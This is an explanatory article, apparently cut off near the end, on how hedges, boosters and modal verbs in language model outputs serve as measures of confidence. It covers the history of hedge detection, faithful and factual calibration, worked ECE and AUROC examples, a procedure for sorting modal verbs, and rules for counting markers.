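# Hedges and modal verbs as measures of uncertainty in language model outputs

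## Hedges, modal verbs and three kinds of confidence

A chatbot asked which planet has the most known moons could reply "It is Saturn", "It is probably Saturn" or "It might be Saturn". All three replies name the same planet and would get the same score against an answer key, but they express different degrees of confidence. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, and their output contains the same qualifications that people put on their claims. Researchers count words such as "probably" and "might" in that output to estimate how confident a model is, and users judge its confidence less formally from the same words.

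A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "maybe" or "I think". A booster, which some authors call a "strengthener", increases that commitment, as "definitely" does. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, uses the example "You misunderstood this paragraph". Adding "I am sure that" strengthens the claim, and changing it to "You might have misunderstood" softens it. Hedges and boosters are both epistemic markers ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). Modal verbs such as "might" and "must" are epistemic markers when they express how likely something is, as in "it might rain", but they can also express permission, duty and ability.

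A sentence without a marker, such as "It is Saturn", is a plain assertion. Readers tend to take it as a claim to know, so the absence of a marker also carries information. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore treat "no hedge" as a marker when they compare a model's wordings.

### From penguins to chatbots

The linguist George Lakoff gave hedges their name in the early 1970s. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, described them as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in category membership. A robin is clearly a bird, whereas a penguin is sort of a bird. His list of hedges includes "sort of", "roughly", "technically" and even "very", but not "might" or "maybe". Someone can call a penguin sort of a bird without having any doubts about penguins. The paper mentions doubt about whether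 a claim is true only in passing, when Lakoff reports Robin Lakoff's observation that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion.

That kind of doubt became a practical problem in biomedicine. Programs that extract facts from research papers, such as which proteins interact, must not record a guess as a finding. Light, Qiu and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Language of Bioscience*, used a hand-made list of cue words to search for speculative sentences in research abstracts. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, released more than 20,000 sentences from clinical reports, papers and abstracts, in which linguists had marked each speculative word and the stretch of text it governs. *Hedge Scope Detection in Biomedical Texts* reports that 17.69% of the corpus's sentences from abstracts and 22.29% of those from full papers are speculative. The BioScope linguists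 also found that a cue word does not always hedge. For example, "appear" can mean "seem", but it means "emerge" when larvae appear two days after their siblings. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, ran a hedge detection competition on biological articles and Wikipedia. Their list of typical cues begins with the auxiliaries "may", "might", "can", "would", "should" and "could".

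All this work dealt with what an author had committed to in the text. With a language model, researchers can also ask the same question twenty times and compare the replies, and they can check the answers against an answer key. Earlier researchers could not question the author of an abstract this way, and the detection programs had no answer key for the speculation they found.

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook. Human annotators labelled each reply for correctness and for whether it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or answered confidently. The chatbot's confident wording was a poor guide to correctness. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic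 answer with a confidence label, either a number such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". This kept the label separate from the wording of the answer, and most later research used a similar format. Of the 53 papers since 2022 that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% used numbers and only 19% considered markers that form a natural part of the answer.

### Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy

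Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy can differ. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording makes the speaker sound. Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives, regardless of wording. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct.

A user who reads "It might be Saturn" and decides to check has made two inferences. The first is that the model favours Saturn only weakly, because it used the word "might". The second is that Saturn is more likely to be wrong, because weakly favoured answers are wrong more often. The hedge works as a warning only if both inferences are sound.

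A model's wording can misrepresent its confidence in two ways. It might name Saturn in twenty samples out of twenty and still hedge its answer with "might", perhaps out of politeness or because such phrases were common in the training text. Or it might name Saturn ten times and Jupiter ten times, while the one reply that reaches the user is "It is Saturn". In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call these faults unnecessary hedging and lack of hedging.

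A model's answer can be false even when its wording accurately conveys the model's confidence. For years Jupiter was the planet with the most known moons, but it no longer is. A model trained mostly on older text might still name Jupiter every time, so the unhedged answer "It is Jupiter" would match the model's confidence despite being out of date.

A single reply seldom shows which inference failed. Mielke and colleagues quote a chatbot that was asked which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone. It chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material". The answer is confident and false, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the model strongly favoured feathers, in which case it needs better knowledge, or would have picked stone on the next attempt, in which case less confident wording would have helped the user.

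### Asking the same question again

Intrinsic confidence does not appear on the page, so researchers have to estimate it. The usual method exploits the randomness in how a model picks its words, which lets the same question produce different answers. Yona and colleagues take the answer they want to assess, sample 20 more answers to the same question, and use a second model as a judge of whether each new answer contradicts the original. The estimate is

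intrinsic confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ number of sampled answers).

Suppose the original answer is that Barack Obama was born in 1961. A new sample reading "August 4, 1961" agrees with it, and so does "I think he was born in 1961". "Probably 1955" contradicts it. The judge ignores hedges in the new samples and compares only the claims, which keeps the estimate separate from expressed confidence. If three of the 20 samples contradict the original, intrinsic confidence is 0.85. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand. The confidence scores based on their labels correlated at 0.97 with those based on the judge's.

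That procedure suits short answers with one claim. In longer responses, the number and order of claims change from sample to sample, so Liu and Cohan score each sentence by the share of newly sampled responses that contradict it.

Repeated sampling measures consistency, which is only a proxy for how strongly the model favours an answer. The estimate depends on how much randomness the experimenter allows. With none, every sample is identical and every answer scores 1. Vague answers also score well, since "a gas giant" contradicts neither Saturn nor Jupiter. The model that always names Jupiter gets the maximum score for a false answer. That score is correct because the method estimates the model's state, and whether the answer is true has to be checked separately.

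### Factual and faithful calibration

Calibration is agreement between a confidence and what it is supposed to track. Factual calibration compares confidence with the share of answers that are correct. If a factually calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to a large set of answers, nine in ten of them are correct. Faithful calibration compares expressed confidence with intrinsic confidence, so it tests whether readers can infer the model's internal state from its words, regardless of whether its answers are correct. A test that compares hedges with correctness combines both relationships, so a poor result does not show whether the hedges misrepresent the model's intrinsic confidence, that confidence fails to match its accuracy, or both.

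Yona and colleagues turn faithfulness into a score. For each claim in a response, they estimate its decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. They take the absolute gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, average the gaps over all claims, and subtract the average from 1. For example, a response might state flatly that Obama is an American politician and continue, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If the first claim has decisiveness 1 and intrinsic confidence 1, and the second has decisiveness 0.5 and intrinsic confidence 0.9, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and their average is 0.2. The response scores 0.8 because its hedge is stronger than the model's intrinsic confidence warrants.

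A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. If it always answers "It is Jupiter", it is faithful, but its factual calibration is very poor. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could also become calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. It would then hedge on the kinds of questions that tend to be answered wrongly, but its hedges would carry no information about its own state. They would still help a user decide which answers to check, but they would not help a researcher who wants to infer the model's state from its words.

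An experimenter can score a single response for faithfulness by asking the model the same question again, but can judge factual calibration only across many answers. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly gives the remainder of 23 divided by 4 as 3 and labels its confidence "Medium". That label is fair if about half of all the answers that carry it are correct, even though this one is correct.

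### Ten invented answers

Two measures dominate this research, and they reward different things. Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence. Within each group it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

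AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and states a confidence each time:

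| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.17 |
| 85% | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.445, which is very poor. The model's stated confidence averages about 90%, but only half of its answers are correct.

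AUROC compares each of the five correct answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The four correct answers at 95% outrank all five wrong ones, for 20 points. The correct answer at 90% outranks the three wrong answers at 85% and ties with the two at 90%, which adds 4 points because each tie counts as half. The AUROC is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A user who discarded every answer below 95% would remove all five wrong answers and lose only one correct one.

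So the signal ranks the answers very well, but its numbers are far off. Replacing the three labels with 100%, 33% and 0% would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC, because the order stays the same. If the model had instead attached 50% to all ten answers, its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the user couldn't tell which answers to check.

The distinction matters for hedges because they have no fixed numerical values. AUROC only requires ranking them by confidence, for example "might" below "probably" and "probably" below a plain assertion. ECE requires assigning a percentage to each expression, so a poor ECE may reflect the choice of percentages as much as the model.

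### Words, percentages and token probabilities

Hedges have two main alternatives as signals of confidence. One is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These probabilities come directly from the model's computation, but Lin and colleagues object that they depend on the wording as well as the claim. "Saturn", "It's Saturn" and "The planet Saturn" split the probability between them although they give the same answer. If each phrasing had a probability of 0.3, the claim would have a probability of 0.9, even though no single phrasing looked likely. Adding up the paraphrases' probabilities works for a short answer, but a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list. Token probabilities are also unavailable to a reader who has only the finished text.

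The other alternative is a stated percentage. Researchers often use it because it needs no such access and is easy to extract and score, but they usually have to prompt the model for it. Ulmer and colleagues add that a figure such as 65% can suggest unsupported precision, and that some numbers appear more often than others in a model's training text. In newspapers, 100 is especially common, often in quotations from people who claim absolute certainty, so a model may write a high number merely because such numbers are common in that text. The older psychological studies in their survey found that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners tend to prefer numbers, so human preferences don't determine which format to use.

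Hedges are already in the text and take almost no extra computation to produce. They attach to individual claims, so a long answer can hedge Obama's birth year but not his profession. Repeated sampling takes far more computation, which is why Liu and Cohan treat it as an offline test and hedges as the signal for everyday use. If the test showed that a model's hedges track its intrinsic confidence, users could rely on the hedges instead of sampling twenty extra answers. Researchers could do the same with old transcripts, including those from withdrawn models that nobody can sample again.

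## Sorting modal verbs into certain and uncertain sets

Anyone who wants to measure confidence by counting modal verbs first has to decide which verbs indicate confidence and which indicate doubt. The usual split puts "must" and "will" on the certain side and "might", "may" and "could" on the uncertain side. The certain set often also includes "is", which appears in many plain assertions.

Human ratings fit this split fairly well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sentences that five people rated for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" averaged 55. A plain statement that two people first met in South Carolina averaged 78, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. These are single examples with different content, and the first also hedges with "If I recall correctly", but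 they suggest that readers take a plain assertion as confident, though not completely confident.

"Can", "should" and "would" are harder to place. "Can" usually expresses ability ("she can swim"), permission ("you can go now") or something that sometimes happens ("it can snow in April"). English speakers rarely use it to guess about a particular case. Someone unsure where a toy is would say "it might be in the blue box", not "it can be in the blue box". But "it can't be in the red box" does express likelihood, and is about as strong as "must".

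"Should" expresses advice in "you should apologise" and a prediction in "the train should arrive at six", though a weaker one than "will". "Would" mostly describes hypothetical situations, and a speaker can be completely sure that "if it rained, they would cancel the match". It also appears in hedging phrases such as "I would say". The same five people gave "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" an average of 62, but the whole phrase softens the claim, so it makes more sense to count the phrase than the verb.

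### The same verb in different sets

Published sets differ partly because researchers worked with different texts. Farkas and colleagues listed cues for speculation in biological articles and Wikipedia. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) counted hedges and boosters in the reasons that four models gave for their verdicts on personal disputes from Reddit. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, 2025) built pairs of certain and uncertain sentences to compare a model's internal activity on each. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) introduced short stories in which the evidence determines the right modal, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reused them to examine a model's internal workings.

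| Work | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Farkas and colleagues | none (the list covers only hedges) | "may", "might", "can", "would", "should", "could" |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | no modal verbs | "might", "could", "may" |
| Sridhar and colleagues | "must", "should" | "might", "could" |
| Li and colleagues | "must", "have to" | "may", "might" |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | "is", "did", "must" | "might", "could", "may" |

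All five sets list "might" as uncertain. None lists "may" or "could" as certain, and none includes "will". The sets differ most on "should", which Farkas and colleagues treat as a hedge and Sridhar and colleagues treat as a sign of certainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva exclude both "should" and "would" because these verbs express obligations or hypothetical situations in their texts.

Each choice makes more sense given the texts it came from. In a biology article, "this mutation should reduce binding" is a cautious prediction. In a verdict on a family quarrel, "you should have told her" assigns blame. In such verdicts, researchers would count blame as confidence if they used Sridhar and colleagues' set, and as doubt if they used Farkas and colleagues' list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that their exclusions may not suit other kinds of text.

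### Likelihood, duty and ability

Besides the epistemic use of modals, linguists distinguish a deontic use, for duty or permission, and a dynamic use, for ability. Most English modals have at least two of the three. "Must" expresses an inference in "you must be tired" and a duty in "you must pay by Friday." "May" expresses a guess in "she may be asleep" and permission in "you may leave the table." "Could" expresses a past ability in "she could swim at four" and a reproach in "you could have told her," although it looks like one of the safest hedges.

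Modal verbs can express obligation as well as certainty, and a word count that ignores this mixes the two. Sridhar and colleagues took sentences with "must" or "should" from a collection of persuasive claims released by the AI company Anthropic, blanked out the verb, and offered a certain and an uncertain replacement. For "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security," the replacements are "must" and "might". They treat the two versions as the same claim at different levels of certainty. But "must" here expresses an obligation to do more, while "might" turns the sentence into a prediction that governments and companies possibly will. Someone could be certain that governments must do more and equally certain that they won't. Differences between a model's responses to the two versions may therefore come from the change from obligation to prediction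 as well as from any change in certainty.

The same difficulty affects Sridhar and colleagues' introductory example. Two prompts describe a patient with the classic symptoms of a heart attack, and one ends "The physician should" while the other ends "The physician could". The model continued the first with firm instructions and the second with a wider range of options. They suggest that this may show how the model interprets uncertainty. However, a doctor who was certain of the diagnosis could use either word, "should" to recommend an action or "could" to list the options.

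The surrounding words often show which sense a modal verb has. "She must have paid" usually expresses an inference, while "she must pay" usually expresses a duty. Verbs for states, such as "be" and "know", are more likely than action verbs to signal an inference. But "he may leave at six" could be a guess about his plans or permission to go, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding conversation.

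Liu and Cohan avoid some of these errors by having a language model extract the markers. They instruct it to find expressions that the text uses "to express confidence in the answer", so a hedge is defined by its use in the sentence. In one worked example, the extracted marker is "might", from "She might have been 50 when she passed away." A fixed word list is simpler to reproduce, but it treats every "may" alike, a limitation that van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge in their own method.

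### Doubt in the speaker and possibility in the world

Even a modal verb that concerns possibility doesn't always express uncertainty. Suppose a drug made one patient in ten feel sick in a large trial. A pharmacist who has read the results can say "this drug may cause nausea" with complete confidence, because "may" here means that the drug causes nausea in some patients. If the pharmacist says of one patient, "the drug may have caused her nausea", she is expressing doubt about whether it did.

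A reader who doubts the pharmacist's explanation of one patient's nausea can look for another cause, such as a stomach infection. But looking further into the general warning would only confirm that some patients feel sick and others don't.

Ulmer and colleagues describe a related division in machine learning. Data uncertainty comes from randomness, noise or ambiguity that nobody can resolve, and model uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data can usually reduce. Engineers also call model uncertainty "epistemic uncertainty", using "epistemic" in a narrower sense than linguists do. A coin toss is random, so "the coin may land heads" can be a fully informed answer.

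Suppose a model writes "this drug may cause nausea" in all twenty of its samples, so its intrinsic confidence in that claim is 1. A judge that read "may" as a hedge and assigned a decisiveness of 0.5 would record a gap of 0.5 and wrongly mark the claim as unnecessarily hedged. Medical answers contain many general claims of this kind, so a count of "may" could make a model look hesitant merely because drugs affect people differently.

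A modal can express the speaker's doubt or mean that something happens in some cases. One way to tell these uses apart is to replace the modal with "sometimes" or "in some cases". "This drug may cause nausea" keeps its meaning when rewritten as "This drug sometimes causes nausea". But "The drug may have caused her nausea" doesn't mean "The drug sometimes caused her nausea", so the modal there expresses the speaker's doubt.

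### Does "must" weaken a claim?

"Must" is classed as certain in three of the five sets above, but semanticists have argued about its strength for decades. Lauri Karttunen described the puzzle in *Possible and Must* (1972). In standard modal logic, something is necessary if it is true in every situation compatible with what is known. The actual situation is one of these, so whatever is necessary is also true. If "must" expressed this kind of necessity, "John must have left" would be at least as strong as "John has left", but to most listeners it sounds weaker.

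One response is to give "must" a weaker meaning. On Angelika Kratzer's influential account, a claim with "must" has to hold only in the most normal situations compatible with the evidence. Suppose John's coat is missing and his office is dark, which normally means he has left. "John must have left" can then be correct even if he is sitting in the dark with his coat on.

In *Must … Stay … Strong!* (2010), Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies argue that "must" keeps its full logical strength and also signals that the speaker reached the conclusion indirectly. "It must be raining" sounds odd from someone watching a downpour through the window, but natural from someone who sees only wet umbrellas in the hallway. On this account, listeners mistake indirectness for weakness. Von Fintel and Gillies support it with a case where the inference leaves no doubt. If a ball is in one of three boxes, and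 it isn't in the first or the second, it must be in the third. They also point out that "it must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds like a contradiction, which is hard to explain if "must" leaves room for error.

Daniel Lassiter defends the weaker reading of "must" in *Must, Knowledge, and (In)directness* (2016). He found writers who say that something must be so and then add that they aren't certain. He also ran a lottery experiment in which most participants accepted a "must" sentence saying that an unlikely outcome had not happened, although they knew it was possible. Far fewer accepted that anyone knew this or was certain of it. If "must" were as strong as von Fintel and Gillies claim, participants should have accepted it no more often than "know". Von Fintel and Gillies replied in *Still Going Strong* (2021), and the dispute remains open.

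Both sides accept that "must" typically marks an inference, which may matter more than its exact strength to someone counting words. A model is likely to write "must" when it infers something from clues and "is" when it states a fact directly. If its "must" sentences are wrong more often than its plain assertions, the word may be weak, or the questions that call for inference may be harder. Lassiter's examples are still a good reason not to treat "must" and "definitely" as interchangeable.

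### Stories with one right modal

Li and colleagues asked whether language models understand these verbs. Earlier researchers studying verbal confidence had mostly assumed that they do, and tried to get models to use the right expressions at the right time. But a model that can't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate uses of "may" can't use the word to report its confidence, even if it estimates that confidence well.

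They begin with a framework from the linguist Kasper Boye, which divides epistemic meaning into evidence and commitment. Evidence is the source of a claim, for instance seeing something, hearing about it or inferring it. Commitment is the speaker's degree of certainty, and it has three levels:

- Full support covers knowledge and certainty.
- Partial support covers probability and weaker uncertainty.
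- Neutral support covers bare possibility and complete uncertainty.

Li and colleagues classify epistemic necessity, the meaning of "must", under partial support, which fits Lassiter's view better than von Fintel and Gillies's. But in Li and colleagues' stories, "has to" is the right choice only when the evidence has ruled out every alternative, as in von Fintel and Gillies's example of the ball.

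The stories adapt a task that psychologists use to study how children learn modals. In one story, a peanut is hidden in a black, purple or blue box. The story has two versions, which differ only in the clue and the modal. In the necessity version, the reader learns that the peanut isn't in the black or purple box, so it "has to" be in the blue box. In the possibility version, the reader learns only that it isn't in the black box, so it "may" be in the blue box.

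Li and colleagues used 150 stories from five templates, including a detective plot and a trip between cities. Fifty were basic stories like the one about the peanut. Another fifty began with a worked example, and the remaining fifty were counterfactual. For example, Tom moved the peanut yesterday, and the model has to say where it would be if he hadn't. Each question was asked in three ways. Depending on the version, the model had to fill a gap with "may" or "has to", pick the right word by number, or pick the better of two whole sentences by number.

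They tested eight models from 2024, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four with 70 or 72 billion. They report both ordinary accuracy and paired accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions of a story right. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same word twice. The right words differ within a pair, so repeating a word gets exactly one answer right. The share is therefore twice the difference between accuracy and paired accuracy.

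| Model | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | Same word for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6% | 59.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% | 9% |

Qwen2 7B almost always gave the same word whether one box remained or two, and its accuracy was 51.2%. Random guessing would give a similar accuracy but would get both versions right about a quarter of the time, more often than Qwen2 7B did. The larger models did much better, although Llama 3 70B still gave the same word for both versions in about two pairs out of five.

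All four model families did better on necessity than on possibility. Averaged over the two sizes, the odds of a right answer were between 2.4 and 7.3 times as high when "has to" was correct. The models were therefore more prone to overstate their evidence than to understate it. Overstating is the more serious error, because "it has to be in the blue box" is unsupported when two boxes remain, while "it may be in the blue box" is still true when only the blue box remains. Llama 3 8B seems to be an exception, since the regression results imply that it did about equally well on both versions.

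Li and colleagues expected the worked example to help, but it didn't clearly improve any family's results, and Qwen2.5 did worse with it. They describe the effects of story type and question format as small and inconsistent. Even so, the estimates for all four families suggest better performance when choosing between whole sentences. A score from the gap-filling questions alone would make the models look less capable.

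Adults scored between 97% and 100% on similar stories in an earlier study by Ozturk and Papafragou (2015), but the comparison is indirect because Li and colleagues didn't test people on their own stories. The best of the 2024 models already came close to that range, and the low scores of the smaller ones are weak evidence about current large models. The test also made models choose between "may" and "has to", so they couldn't answer "it's in the blue box", as many people would after ruling out two boxes.

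A second experiment replaced the modals with "know", "believe" and "doubt". In one story, Hannah leaves the hall and Amelia moves some corn from a drawer to a bathtub. The model then has to fill in the blanks in sentences about the story. The answer key has "know" for "I _ the corn is in the bathtub" and "believe" for "I _ Hannah will look for the corn in the drawer". Accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 72.8%, against 33% for guessing, and no model got all eight sentences about a story right more than 5.6% of the time. The models did far better on facts than on characters' beliefs. Part of that difference may come from the answer key, since a person who watched the scene could reasonably say "I know Hannah will look in the drawer". The answers for the box stories are less debatable, because the correct modal can be worked out by elimination.

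With trivia questions, an answer key can show whether a model that says "it might be Saturn" has the right planet, but not whether "might" is the right modal. That depends on the model's intrinsic confidence, which researchers can only estimate. If the modal fits badly, they can't tell whether the model misjudged its confidence or misunderstood the word. The stories contain all the evidence and require no outside knowledge, so a wrong modal points more directly to a misunderstanding of the word. The stories can also be set in invented worlds, since people hedge about those as readily as about real ones, and the details are unlikely to be in the training text.

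Passing the stories shows only that a model can match a modal verb to evidence it has just read, which is a separate skill from matching one to its own confidence in a remembered fact. A model can correctly choose "may" when a story leaves two boxes possible and still write "it is Saturn" when its sampled answers are split between Saturn and Jupiter.

### A procedure for sorting modals

The following steps apply to a modal in its context, so whoever does the sorting should read at least the sentences on either side.

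1. Replace the modal with "it is possible that", "it is likely that" or "it follows that". If none of these keeps the meaning, the modal probably expresses duty, permission, advice or ability, and it belongs in neither set.
2. If "possible" fits, try "sometimes" or "in some cases". If the meaning survives, the possibility is part of the claim. Treat the sentence as a plain assertion unless it contains another marker.
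3. Look for a negation. "It can't be" expresses certainty that something is false, while "it might not be" is still uncertain.
4. Put the remaining cases of "might", "may" and "could" in the uncertain set, and "will", "must" and "have to" in the certain set. Tag "must" and "have to" as inferences. "Should" goes in the uncertain set when it makes a prediction, with a tag of its own.
5. If two readings are still possible, as in "he may leave at six", label the modal unclear and report how many such cases there are.

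Applied to six sentences, the procedure gives these results:

| Sentence | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "She might have been 50 when she died." | She had one age at death, and the speaker is unsure of it. | Uncertain |
| "You must pay by Friday." | "It follows that you pay" changes the meaning, which is a duty. | Neither set |
| "This drug may cause nausea." | "Sometimes causes" keeps the meaning. | Plain assertion |
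| "It isn't in the red or the green box, so it must be in the blue one." | "It follows that" fits. | Certain, tagged as inference |
| "The parcel should arrive tomorrow." | "It is likely that" fits, and the speaker allows for a delay. | Uncertain, tagged as prediction |
| "It can't be in the red box." | The negation rules the red box out. | Certain that the claim is false |

Counting the words alone would misclassify at least two of these sentences, recording the payment deadline as confidence and the warning about nausea as doubt. The sentence about the parcel is harder to classify because "should" expresses a fairly strong expectation, and a researcher with enough examples could give it a middle category. The tags make these choices easy to revisit. For "must", a researcher can run the analysis with and without it in the certain set, and report both results if they differ.

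## Building a hedge list and counting markers in a text

A useful hedge list includes modal verbs, adverbs such as "perhaps", verbs such as "seem" and phrases such as "as far as I know". Counting these markers also requires rules for finding them in running text. Researchers can search for a fixed list of words, use a language model to pick out the markers, or have people mark them by hand.

| Method | Cost | Transparency | Typical errors |
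|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost nothing once the list exists | Anyone can rerun the search and see why a word counted | Counts words used in another sense and misses phrases that aren't on the list |
| Language model | At least one model call per sentence or batch | Readers can inspect the prompt, but not the reason for each decision | Extracts words that aren't hedges and follows its instructions unevenly |
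| Human coders | Many hours of reading | Written guidelines explain most decisions | Tired coders miss markers, and coders disagree about borderline cases |

Most large collections would take human coders too long to label in full. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had about 164,000 explanations of moral verdicts, totaling roughly 15 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours just to read them. Human coders therefore usually label a sample, which researchers use to check one of the faster methods.

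### Choosing the words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a list of twelve hedges ("seem", "appear", "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain") and seven boosters ("clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely"). They modelled it on LIWC, a program that psychologists use to count categories of words, but kept only words that reliably expressed confidence or doubt in the texts they studied.

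The list leaves out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which can look like cautious words, because none of the 200 random occurrences checked was a hedge. About two-thirds were judgements, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were remarks such as "It's reasonable to feel upset". "This seems reasonable" would be a hedge, but the list already counts it through "seems".

Ulmer and colleagues built a much longer list by gathering markers from earlier papers, asking chatbots for more and having a linguist check the result. It has over 200 entries, including phrases such as "take it with a grain of salt", and a neutral category for words such as "can" and "arguably". A long list finds more markers, but many of its entries are also ordinary words. Ulmer and colleagues class "evidence" and "fact" as strengtheners, so "there is no evidence for this" could count as a sign of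 confidence unless another rule removes it.

### Matching rules

A plain text search for "may" also finds "maybe" and "dismay", and a search for "certain" finds "uncertain", which means the opposite. Word boundaries prevent this by requiring each match to begin and end at the edge of a word. In regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, the rule for "may" is `\bmay\b`. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use such boundaries but allow any ending after "seem" and "appear", so one entry covers "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". However, the entry for "appear" also matches "appearance". Their search also ignores capitalization, so it would count the month in "they met in May" as a hedge.

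Negation needs its own rule because "not clearly" doesn't express confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discard a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs within the three words before it. This correctly removes "clearly" from "It is not clearly wrong". But in "I do not think it is clearly wrong", "not" is four words before "clearly", so "clearly" still counts as a booster. The rule also wrongly discards "perhaps" in "It was not kind, and perhaps she knew it", because "not" negates "kind" but falls within three words of "perhaps". "Might not" correctly stays a hedge because the rule checks only the preceding words.

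"I am not certain" expresses doubt, but a program that discards "certain" because of the "not" records no marker at all. The simplest remedy is to list "not certain" as a separate hedge, as Ulmer and colleagues do.

Entries on a hedge list can overlap. If "certain", "not certain" and "almost certain" are all on a list, a simple search counts "almost certain" twice, once as the phrase and once as "certain". Ulmer and colleagues correct for this by subtraction. If "certain" occurs ten times in a text, including three times in "almost certain" and twice in "not certain", subtracting those five leaves five occurrences of "certain" by itself. A researcher can get the same result by searching for the longest entries first and blanking out each match before searching for the shorter ones.

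Counting hedges in quotations can attribute someone else's doubt to the model. If an answer quotes an email containing "I might be late", the hedge belongs to the email's writer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quoted text in because their models rarely quoted anything and a manual inspection suggested that it made little difference. Quoted hedges could matter a great deal in summaries of interviews or court documents. Removing text between quotation marks helps, but it misses reported speech such as "He said he might move".

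### Extracting markers with a language model

Besides judging words in context, a language model can find phrases missing from a prepared list. Liu and Cohan split each answer into sentences and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with instructions and about twenty worked examples. The model should extract "I think" and "I could be mistaken" from "I think the Warcraft wiki says 13,000 years, but I could be mistaken". It should also extract boosters, such as "it's clear that" at the start of a sentence.

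A second prompt merges variants so they share one count. It groups "possible" with "possibly", and "could possibly" with "could potentially", but keeps "probably" apart from "possibly" because they express different degrees of confidence. Some merges lose information. For example, the prompt reduces "appears to probably" to "appears to", although "probably" may change how sure the speaker sounds.

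To check the extraction, Liu and Cohan labelled 300 samples by hand. About 3% of the markers the model extracted were wrong (a precision of 0.97), and it missed none of the real markers (a recall of 1.0). It could still miss some in other texts. If the samples contained 200 markers, for example, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

These scores also depend on what the human labellers accept as a marker. In one example from GPT-5, "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae", the extracted marker is "often", which expresses frequency here rather than doubt. The prompt is also inconsistent, since it forbids phrases that mention "information" but extracts "based on the available information" in one of its worked examples. It excludes "most biographical accounts indicate" because the phrase doesn't fit sentences on other topics, even though it softens a claim.

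Models can have particular trouble with hedged text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked GPT-4.1-mini to classify free-form advice by whom it blamed. The model labeled 40% of the replies as giving no verdict, while human annotators gave that label to 15% to 19%. The researchers suspect that the model misclassified hedged or advice-like replies as refusals to judge. Extracting markers is a different task, but because of this result, a check should include plenty of heavily hedged answers.

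### Units and scores

The choice of unit determines what a hedge can be compared with:

- **Word.** Counting individual markers shows which expressions a model prefers, but not which claims they qualify.
- **Sentence.** Programs can split text into sentences fairly reliably, and most short answers make one claim per sentence.
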